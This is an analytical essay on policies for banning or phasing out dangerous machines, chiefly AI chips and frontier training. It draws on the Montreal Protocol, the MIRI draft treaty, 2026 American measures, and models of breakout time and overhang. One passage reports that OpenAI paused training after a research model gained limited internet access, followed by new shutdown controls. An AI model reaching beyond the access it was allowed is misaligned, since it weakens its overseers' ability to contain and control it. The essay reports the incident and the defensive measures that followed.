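A government that wanted to remove machines selectively could work as follows:

1. List the classes of machine.
2. Score each class for danger and for usefulness.
3. Map which classes need which others.
4. Remove the dangerous classes on which little depends.
5. Build substitutes for dangerous classes on which a lot depends, then remove those too.
6. Review the scores and the map, and repeat.

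The table's scores out of ten are invented for illustration. The table assumes that nothing else needs the AI machines or the medical devices. Controllers run the power stations and factories that every other class needs, and engineers use PCs to program the controllers. So removing either PCs or controllers eventually stops everything.

| Class | Danger | Usefulness | Usefulness lost if removed | Danger removed | Loss per point of danger |
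|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI clusters | 9 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.6 |
| Small AI servers | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| PCs and phones | 2 | 9 | 38 | 17 | 2.2 |
| Industrial controllers | 1 | 8 | 38 | 17 | 2.2 |
| Medical devices | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The government would first close frontier AI clusters, the very large sets of chips that train leading models. It could do this within a year or so and still let small servers run the finished models. The small servers would be next, but hospitals might be using them to read scans, so the government would first have to train more radiologists or move that work to a few monitored sites. That might take ten years.

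Removing everything reduces usefulness by 2.2 points for each point of danger removed. This average is not much higher than the figure for the small servers alone, but it is misleading because the clusters account for more than half of the danger. Once the clusters are gone, removing everything else reduces usefulness by 33 points and danger by 8, or 4.1 points of usefulness for each point of danger. Once the small servers are gone too, removing the rest reduces usefulness by 27 points and danger by 4, a ratio of 6.8. A government that removes machines in this order can stop when the next removal is no longer worth it.

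The result depends on the scores. Someone who fears that a person with an ordinary PC could design a plague might give PCs and phones 9 for danger instead of 2. The clusters would still go first, but removing the last three classes would then reduce usefulness by only 2.5 points for each point of danger removed, and the case for removing them too would be much stronger. Adding up danger scores also makes little sense if one of the dangers is extinction.

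The map can also change. If power companies came to rely on AI models that only frontier clusters could run, removing the clusters would cause a loss of 38 points instead of 5. This is an example of Kaczynski's dependence problem and a good reason to repeat the mapping often. A government could also forbid essential services from relying on any class of machine it plans to remove.

The procedure doesn't specify who assigns the scores. Owners know the most about their machines and have the most to gain from a low danger score. In *Erewhon* the parties argued for years about a single laundry press, and a real government would have thousands of products to classify.

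### The Montreal Protocol

The best-documented phase-out of a technology is that of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty. CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) traces how the Montreal Protocol grew. It first covered some CFCs and halons (gases used in fire extinguishers). Richer countries initially had to halve their CFC use by the late 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had a grace period during which they could increase their use.

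| Limit on CFCs | Richer countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| No further growth | 1989 | 1999 |
| First large cut | 75 per cent by 1994 | 50 per cent by 2005 |
| Second large cut | None | 85 per cent by 2007 |
| End of production and new supply | 1996 | 2010 |

The Montreal Protocol's limits got stricter over time, whereas the American limits on computer exports kept getting looser. Tightening the protocol was easier because faster cuts to chemicals already on the list take effect automatically, although members have to ratify any amendment that adds new chemicals. It also helped that the American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs and expected to sell the substitutes.

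The treaty limits production and trade, so people could keep their refrigerators until they broke, and engineers could refill them with recycled gas. Members could also ask for exemptions where no substitute was ready, as they did for asthma inhalers. Some exceptions last a long time. Airlines still use a halon to put out fires, more than thirty years after richer countries stopped making it for ordinary purposes. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that from 2030 to 2040, developing countries may use a later group of gases, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), at an average of 2.5 per cent of their earlier level a year, but only to service cooling equipment that already exists on 1 January 2030.

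Poorer countries joined partly because richer ones paid the extra costs through a fund set up in 1990. Members agreed on nearly $1 billion for 2024–2026. For 2027–2029, the treaty's technical panel first estimated that countries would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion, but some donors complained that the previous sum had far exceeded what countries needed. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that members approved $695 million in November. Countries had another reason to join, because the treaty restricts trade in the controlled gases with countries outside it.

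The Montreal Protocol has worked very well. It has 198 members, and 197 have ratified each of the amendments on ozone-depleting gases. The ozone layer is on course to recover by 2066, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026). CFCs also trap heat, and IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations, cites an estimate that the original measures will prevent up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

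The substitutes also caused problems. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which damage ozone less but still damage it, so the treaty had to phase those out too. They then turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members agreed to cut HFCs as well. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Ellul might have seen this history as support for his view. It is at least a strong argument for the review step in any phase-out.

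People also cheated. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that annual world emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using the gas because it was cheaper. In 2019 another team traced 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by that year world emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

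The cheating went on for about six years before anyone reported it, although CFC-11 is unusually easy to detect. The gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and lasts for decades, so an instrument on a Hawaiian mountain can pick up the effect of factories in China. A hidden computer emits nothing that can be tracked this way. Even gas monitoring leaves gaps, and members are still arguing over why measured emissions of one HFC exceed what countries report. The ozone layer could tolerate a few years of illegal emissions, but inspectors enforcing a ban on superintelligence would have less room for error if its supporters are right about the danger.

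The treaty is most encouraging for removing a single class of machine that has few makers. It is much less encouraging for a total ban, because a refrigerator without CFCs still keeps food cold, whereas most substitutes for a computer are slower and need far more people.

### What makes a schedule hold

Researchers who study deliberate phase-outs sometimes call them "exnovation", the opposite of innovation. Most of the cases they study come from energy. Dirk Arne Heyen, Lukas Hermwille and Timon Wehnert argued in *Out of the Comfort Zone!* (2017) that promoting a new technology is not enough to end an old one, and that governments also have to plan the phase-out and help the people who lose out.

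Germany's exit from nuclear power shows the risk of setting fixed dates. A 2002 law limited how long reactors could run. In 2010 a new government extended their lives by an average of twelve years. Within months, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, it reversed the extension and set a deadline of 2022. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government let the last three reactors run a few months longer, until April 2023. The government agreed to pay the power companies about €2.4 billion, partly for investments they had made while the extension was in force.

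Britain closed its coal power stations with less conflict. In 2015 the government said it wanted them gone by 2025, and the last one shut in September 2024. A carbon tax was already making coal unprofitable by the time of the announcement, and gas and wind power were replacing it, so few companies had a reason to oppose the deadline. Germany still had a large coal-mining industry when it passed a law in 2020 to end coal power by 2038, and it promised up to €40 billion to the mining regions.

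These cases suggest that phase-out deadlines hold when companies can profit from the replacement and the government compensates those that cannot. The evidence comes from only a few countries, though, and the phase-outs that succeeded may have been the easy ones. Sellers may also try to evade a ban by relabelling the product. When the European Union phased out incandescent light bulbs, a German businessman sold them as small heaters called "heatballs" until the authorities stopped him. A ban on AI chips would probably attract similar products.

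AI chips lose their value faster than power stations, which makes them cheaper to phase out. Suppose a company pays $30,000 for a chip and writes off its cost evenly over six years. If the government bans the chip the next day, fair compensation is about $30,000. If it gives four years' notice, the figure is $10,000. However, the chip stays in use for those four years, which matters if such chips are dangerous now.

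The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, choose which technology to use without a central schedule. Each congregation, usually of twenty to forty families, has its own rules, which members review twice a year before communion. They ask how a machine would affect family and community life. Many congregations let members ride in cars but not own them, and some keep a shared telephone in a hut outside so that calls do not interrupt the household. Others allow a simple word processor without internet access.

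More than four-fifths of Amish children join the church as adults, so the rules are evidently bearable. But most people who disagree can leave, and the Amish rely on hospitals and factories that other people run with computers. Their method is a good way to decide which machines to live with, although it offers no protection against a machine that someone else is running.

### The stages in the MIRI draft

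Scher and colleagues suggest a gradual route to their agreement, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China declare that they will not be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. They begin tracking chips and develop ways to verify how people use them.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems each year, and warn each other before major training runs.
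3. They negotiate the limits and test the methods of inspection.
4. The agreement comes into force.
5. Researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely, and governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence.

The scenario has no dates. Its first three stages build trust between governments without removing any machines, and prohibitions on AI companies begin only in the fourth. Unlike Butler's proposal and the Montreal Protocol, the scenario also ends its ban, in the last stage. Under the scenario, this would happen only after a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and could take decades.

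A slow start is hard to reconcile with their own case for acting soon, since they warn that delay lets chips spread and may allow someone to train a dangerous model before any limit exists. They respond that the full agreement lacks political support and that arms control has usually begun with small steps. They also think that one country pausing alone would achieve little. An American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint pause without enforcement elsewhere might gain perhaps a couple of years.

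Once the agreement was in force, its technical body would test new models made within the limits and could change the details of the rules, subject to a veto by the executive council. All members would meet every three years to assess how well the agreement was working.

Supporters say that ordinary users would hardly notice such a ban. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes this case in *Can a technology really be stopped?* It points out that most people do not keep dozens of top AI chips in their garages. It says people could keep today's self-driving cars and chatbots, though ChatGPT would change less often, and medical AI could continue under supervision if it avoided "dangerous generality".

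This is believable for hardware, since Scher and colleagues set their limit at about half a million dollars' worth of chips. Users would still miss out on improvements, and the drafters expect costs to industry and financial markets, which people with pensions invested in AI companies might notice.

The claim also depends on the ban on research, which is meant to keep consumer computers from becoming dangerous. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and say that monitoring them would be morally undesirable in any case. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that the range of legal AI services would have to match what inspectors could verify, so poor verification methods would mean a wider ban.

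### American measures in 2026

Several narrower measures were under discussion or in force in the United States in 2026. Some towns and counties have temporarily stopped approving new data centres, mostly because of worries about electricity, water and noise. St. Charles in Missouri adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025, and New York legislators introduced a bill in February 2026 for a statewide pause of at least three years. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national pause.

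In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed the main public call for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could be done safely, and strong public support for it. The bills in Congress that come closest to such a ban are the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. OpenAI described its own pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

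| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it stops or would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Local data-centre moratoria | In force in some places, for a limited time | New buildings in that place |
| National data-centre moratorium | Proposed, not law | New data centres anywhere in the country |
| Prohibition on superintelligence | Public statement with no legal force | Work on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support |
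| MONITOR Act | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, not law | Release of advanced models without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond limits the government could set |
| OpenAI's pause | Ran from 20 September to 1 October 2026, now over | Training and evaluation of the company's most capable models |

None of these measures removes any machines. A local moratorium may only send the builder to the next county. Even a national moratorium would let companies replace the chips in existing buildings with faster ones. It would also stop the construction of data centres meant for email and bank records, unless it defined AI data centres separately. The advantage of a moratorium is that officials already issue building permits and can stop issuing them.

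The MONITOR Act's approval rule applies at release, when the company has already trained the model and may be using it internally. The SAFE AI Act goes further, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could slow the growth of capabilities. But most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. At the MIRI draft's rate of algorithmic progress, the computing needed for a given capability would fall about fivefold in that time. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though a bill would still need President Trump's signature.

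OpenAI stopped its training runs after a research model gained limited internet access. It has since cut off live internet access during frontier training and built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI could stop the training runs quickly because it knew where its chips were and what they were doing, which a government enforcing a treaty would have to find out. It also decided for itself when to resume, and its pause did not bind its competitors.

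## How each policy can fail over time

A society that wants to get rid of dangerous machines has to keep its policy in force for decades. By comparison, OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, each time for no more than about two weeks. Over decades, the machines not yet removed may cause the disaster the society fears, or removing machines may do more harm than keeping them would have. People may keep using hidden machines, and a later government may repeal the policy.

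### A model with four kinds of harm

A simple model adds these harms together:

Total harm = E + D + L + R

E is the danger from machines that are still legal, D is the disruption from losing machines, L is the danger from leakage (computing that continues despite the ban), and R is the danger that returns if a government repeals the policy.

Suppose all the machines together carry a 1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and call each year of this danger one point. A total in points overstates the probability, because a catastrophe can happen only once. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a 1 per cent danger each month, which adds up to 12 per cent over a year, although the actual probability is about 11 per cent. Fifty years with no policy comes to 50 points, or a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe.

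An immediate and complete ban makes E zero. If a government removes everything evenly over ten years, half the danger remains on average, so E is 10 × ½ × 1 = 5 points. Now suppose that 90 per cent of the danger lies in one class, such as frontier AI clusters. The government removes that class over the first year and everything else over the next nine:

- The dangerous class adds 0.9 × ½ = 0.45 points.
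- The other machines add 0.1 points in the first year and 0.1 × 9 × ½ = 0.45 points after that.

The total is 1 point, a fifth of what the even schedule adds.

The other three terms need more invented inputs. Since the catastrophe would kill everyone, the deaths of 1 per cent of the population count as one point of disruption. (Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than its death toll would give disruption fewer points.) Losing every computer in one day adds 5 points, and living without computers adds another 0.2 points a year. Losing only the dangerous class adds 1 point in all. After the government finishes removing a class, hidden machines still pose 5 per cent of its original danger. Every policy has a 20 per cent chance of repeal halfway through the fifty years, which would bring back 25 years of danger.

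| Policy | E | D | L | R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 0 | 15 | 2.5 | 5 | 22.5 |
| Everything, evenly over ten years | 5 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 21 |
| Dangerous class in the first year, everything else by year ten | 1 | 9 | 2.4 | 5 | 17.4 |
| Dangerous class only, in the first year | 5.5 | 1 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 13.2 |

Removing only the dangerous class does best, even though it leaves a tenth of the danger in place for fifty years. But some plausible changes to the inputs reverse the ranking.

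If the danger exceeds about 2.1 per cent a year, the government does better to go on to remove everything else by year ten. Above about 6.6 per cent a year, removing everything at once is best.

If the danger is spread evenly over all machines, the narrow policy is by far the worst of the four. Suppose it removes a class that makes up a tenth of the machines and carries a tenth of the danger. The remaining machines add 45 points over fifty years, for a total of about 47. Removing that class first also has no advantage over the even schedule. The choice is then between removing all machines at once and removing them all over ten years, and the immediate ban is better if the danger is above about 1.3 per cent a year.

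The chance of repeal can matter as much as the timetable. A total ban loses 5 points if the chance of repeal rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the same as it loses if the removal takes ten years.

### The case against waiting

Under the model's assumption of constant danger, starting five years late loses 5 points. If the danger instead starts at 1 per cent a year and doubles every two years, the same delay loses about 13 points.

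Scher and colleagues expect the danger to grow. A government that waits for a clear sign of danger may get it too late, and delay gives states time to build large secret data centres, which probably did not exist when Scher and colleagues were writing. Most importantly, once anyone has trained a dangerous model, limits on training are no longer enough. Governments must then also control inference, which requires more intrusive inspection. Scher and colleagues say the same applies once AI can do much of the work of AI research, because it could find better algorithms to make up for restricted hardware.

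By late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence on this last point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the company's research priorities, and in the preceding six months they had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

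A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November. It estimated that in October agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed without help 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. The agents' abilities were also uneven, as they succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of the coding tasks for inference, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

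Success at tasks does not show how much faster research is going. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure this at Anthropic by examining internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

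Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, argues that the speed-up in researchers' own work must be much larger than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If better methods alone account for the doubling, the methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
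2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work has sped up, it must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the pace takes still more work. The speed-up today may therefore be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. But Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and the second step depends on a simple economic formula that nobody has tested for this kind of research. If the trend continued, superintelligence would arrive within a year, but Cotra describes this as naive extrapolation.

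Others, including Naam (2026) in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubt that AI that improves AI leads to an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's September report contains one reason for doubt: as agents take over the easier tasks, the tasks hardest to automate delay the rest, and experiments still need computing power. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

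So the condition that Scher and colleagues set no longer fully holds. Models that speed up AI research already exist, and a treaty signed now would have to control their use. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the computing needed for a given ability would fall ninefold each year instead of threefold, and after about 15 months one chip could do work that takes 16 today.

The position is less bad than this suggests, for two reasons. First, a legal set of chips could probably run agents for only a few researchers. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, while the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep would cost $960 a day to rent, assuming $2.50 an hour for each chip. This comparison is rough because list prices include a profit. Second, the strongest models are kept on the companies' own computers, which inspectors could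 watch.

That second advantage may not last. If downloadable models are six to seven months behind the best closed ones at research, as they are at hacking, people will be able to download a model as good as October's by about May 2027, and no government could then recall it. This is a strong reason to limit frontier training soon, but not to remove washing machines any faster.

### The case for waiting

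Waiting gives a government time to prepare. Scher and colleagues want chips to have tamper-resistant parts that report how people use the chips, but these parts are at an early stage of development, so inspectors would at first need constant physical access to them. A few more years of development could make inspection cheaper and less intrusive, and more countries might agree to it. Before a total ban, people could also use the time to train clerks and build lorries that run without computers.

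Waiting may also improve safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) divides the danger of AI into two parts. One grows with every month that people use a model of a given ability, and the other grows with every step to a stronger model. Slowing down adds months without removing any steps, so it reduces the total danger only if researchers use the time to make models safer. In Gan's example, if safety research achieved nothing, a rule making a company use less computing power to improve its models would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

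The best time to start a pause depends on how safety research works. Gan considers a company whose AI would go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. The company pauses for 12 months and puts the computing power this frees into safety research. In one version, better models make the research more productive, but old findings lose some of their value as models change. Starting the pause 9.2 months in is then best, and cuts the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points. If a regulator also caps the risk at 15 per cent a month, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause produces too little lasting knowledge to keep the last and most dangerous models under the cap, and by the time of a later one the company has already exceeded it. Under a stricter cap of about 5 per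 cent a month, no start date works.

These numbers come from judgements about an imagined company, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Still, the example shows that waiting can be rational for someone who knows roughly when the danger will arrive. Scher and colleagues deny that anyone knows this. Their objection is persuasive against waiting to limit frontier training, but it does not apply to preparations governments could make in the meantime, such as counting chips and testing inspections.

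Whether to wait therefore depends on the machine. Removing a hospital's computers is dangerous, and the computers themselves will pose no greater threat next year, so a government loses little by preparing a substitute first. Removing frontier clusters would do little harm unless hospitals and power companies have come to depend on them, and the clusters are likely to become more dangerous with time, so a government has more to lose by waiting.

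### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to reach the forbidden result after it openly breaks the rules or is caught breaking them. If it is long, other countries can try sanctions and negotiation before they consider force. Breakout time depends mainly on how much hardware the policy leaves in place.

| What happens to the hardware | Breakout time | AI that people can still use |
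|---|---|---|
| Chips stay at monitored sites and fabs keep making more | Hours to months, and getting shorter | All permitted uses |
| Chips stay at monitored sites and fabs close | Hours to months at first, longer as chips fail if research also slows | Permitted uses, until the chips wear out |
| Governments destroy the chips and dismantle the fabs | Perhaps a decade or more | Only what runs on ordinary computers |

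The estimate of a decade or more comes from Scher and colleagues, who chose to keep the chips despite the short breakout time. The hours in the table are for a run at the draft's training limit on a very large cluster. Superintelligence might take far more computing than such a run, so breakout could take longer, but nobody knows by how much.

Breakout time can also shrink while everyone obeys. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan imagines two rival countries, one six months ahead of the other. Both stop improving their AI but keep installing chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. If the trailing country starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it starts after two years, it needs only 5.74 months because it has far more chips.

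As the time to respond gets shorter, each country has to pay for closer monitoring to deter the other. Gan estimates when this costs more than the agreement is worth to them:

| Assumption | Month when the agreement stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile, even at the start |

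The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year American and Chinese pause, longer than any of these. The figures in months depend on Gan's assumptions about what each government values, so they are not forecasts. The mechanism is more believable than those figures, and it gets stronger if the rivals are evenly matched. If the country behind had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

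The supply of new chips causes the shrinking, so closing the fabs would stop it. Scher and colleagues would instead let monitored production continue, which makes their agreement easier to accept but harder to keep.

A total ban would have the longest breakout time, because a violator would have to rebuild the machines that design chips and run factories before making any chips. But other countries can act only in the time left after they notice. Suppose, with invented figures, that rebuilding takes fifteen years under a total ban and that inspectors with paper files need ten years to detect it. Other countries then have five years to act. If rebuilding takes only ten years under a ban on AI chips, but satellites reveal the new fab after one year, they have nine years to act.

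### The jump after a pause

Some critics say that a pause creates an overhang, a buildup of unused progress. In their view, factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas during the pause, and when it ends, companies use both to make a sudden leap.

The first half of this argument is sound if production continues. In Gan's example of the imagined company, computing power quadruples in a year. If the company restarts a year late, it could make the progress it had planned with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. It therefore wouldn't have to make the jump, but it would be tempted to if it had competitors.

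It is less clear whether the jump is harmful. Gan calculates the effect of a 12-month pause during which nobody learns anything about safety. A pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the company waits with a fairly safe model and then spends less time with the dangerous ones, while one that comes after month 12.8 raises it. The calculation assumes that a step to a stronger model is equally dangerous whether the company takes it quickly or slowly. If people make more mistakes when they hurry, the catch-up could be worse than the original race, as those who warn of an overhang fear.

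Companies also redirect computing power that they are not allowed to use as planned. In August 2026 OpenAI put extra security restrictions on work with its Astra model. Within a week, the computing power going to Astra in one kind of training fell by 59 per cent, and about 85 per cent of the lost computing power went to other models. A pause on one kind of model may therefore speed up work on others, and some of that work will be useful when the pause ends.

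A rough calculation shows which bans would prevent a jump. Suppose a pause lasts five years. Without a production ban, the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the latest rate Epoch AI has measured. With a ban, chips fail after six years on average. Research cuts the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, or at a tenth of that pace if governments restrict research.

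| During the pause | Effective computing power after five years, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Production and research both continue | About 29,000 times |
| Production continues, research slows to a tenth | About 210 times |
| Production stops, research continues | About 110 times |
| Production stops, research slows to a tenth | About three-quarters |

A production ban alone still leaves a large jump, because ideas accumulate. Only a production ban combined with restrictions on research prevents one. The fabs would also have to stay closed for a time after the pause ends, or reopen slowly, since a country that kept its fabs idle but intact could soon restart them. Scher and colleagues would restrict research but not production, as in the second row, and would deal with the jump by putting a monitored project in charge of the restart.

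A permanent ban has no planned restart, so the problem would arise only if the ban failed. It therefore matters how long bans last.

### How long past bans lasted

Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of *Wired* magazine, surveyed past technology bans in *The Futility of Prohibition*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He looked for every large ban in the last thousand years and found about 40. He counted only official orders against a specific technology by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture, and excluded bans by individuals and small localities.

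Only a few bans lasted a century or more. Kelly gives a hundred years for guns in Japan (though historians dispute that case), two hundred for silk reeling in Italy and three hundred for ocean-going ships in Ming China. He plotted the length of each ban against the year it began and found that later bans were shorter, which he attributes to the faster pace of technology. Kelly also argues that a technology banned in one place thrives elsewhere and eventually returns. He concludes that "prohibitions are in effect postponements" and that nobody can eliminate a technology for good.

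The trend in Kelly's chart is weak evidence because the chart includes only bans that have ended. A ban from 1500 could have lasted four centuries and still appear on it, but a ban from 1980 could appear only if it had ended within a few decades. Recent bans would therefore look shorter even if the typical length had never changed. Kelly also leaves open whether bans worked while they lasted, which he calls a much harder question.

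Kelly's conclusion counts more against some policies than others. A total ban that ends after fifty years has failed, since its supporters wanted the machines gone for good. Scher and colleagues want a postponement, possibly of decades, so they could accept everything Kelly says. His point about other places also applies more to national bans than to a worldwide one, and particular nations or groups adopted the bans he describes.

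In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that history has a surprising number of cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a promising technology that many had thought inevitable. He said in an online comment that his list had reached about 160 candidates, but that many needed much more analysis. Aguirre lists human cloning, inherited genetic changes in humans and advanced biological weapons as technologies that humanity has declined to develop or stopped advancing.

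AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* uses a stricter rule, collecting only cases where someone apparently had a large incentive to pursue a technology and did not. In one group of cases, people held back because of ethical concerns or risks to others, even though they faced no immediate harm themselves. This group includes geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, with an estimated forgone value of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of this century. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws on case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine.

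These collections have the opposite fault to Kelly's chart. They include restraint that is still going on and may end next year. Researchers also set out to find examples of restraint, so the number they find is weak evidence of how often it succeeds. Some cases may not involve restraint. Electric cars lost to petrol cars a century ago, perhaps only because their batteries were poor. Other cases may be secret failures. The Soviet Union appeared to have given up biological weapons while it was making them. Even a strong norm can break, as when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had helped create gene-edited babies.

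The evidence cannot tell whether governments reverse sudden bans more often than gradual ones. Kelly does not sort his cases by speed, and a technology that nobody pursued needs no phase-out. Eight better-known cases give a hint:

| | Later reversed | Not reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Afghanistan's internet shutdown, American Prohibition | China's ban on bitcoin mining |
| Gradual | Germany's nuclear exit, extended in 2010 and then restored | CFCs, leaded petrol, British coal power, incandescent bulbs in the European Union |

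Governments reversed two of the three sudden bans and one of the five gradual ones. If speed made no difference, a split at least this favourable to gradual bans would occur by chance about 29 per cent of the time. The bans are also not a random sample. Governments tend to choose a gradual phase-out when a substitute is on the way, so the substitutes may explain why most of the gradual bans lasted.

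A sudden ban may fail because it hurts many people at once, and they can unite against it while they still remember what they lost. A gradual one may fail because it gives its opponents a new chance to stop it at every deadline, as in Germany. But rebuilding a fab takes longer than repealing a law. If a government has dismantled the chips and the factories, its successors may need a decade to undo the ban, even if it turns out to have been a mistake.
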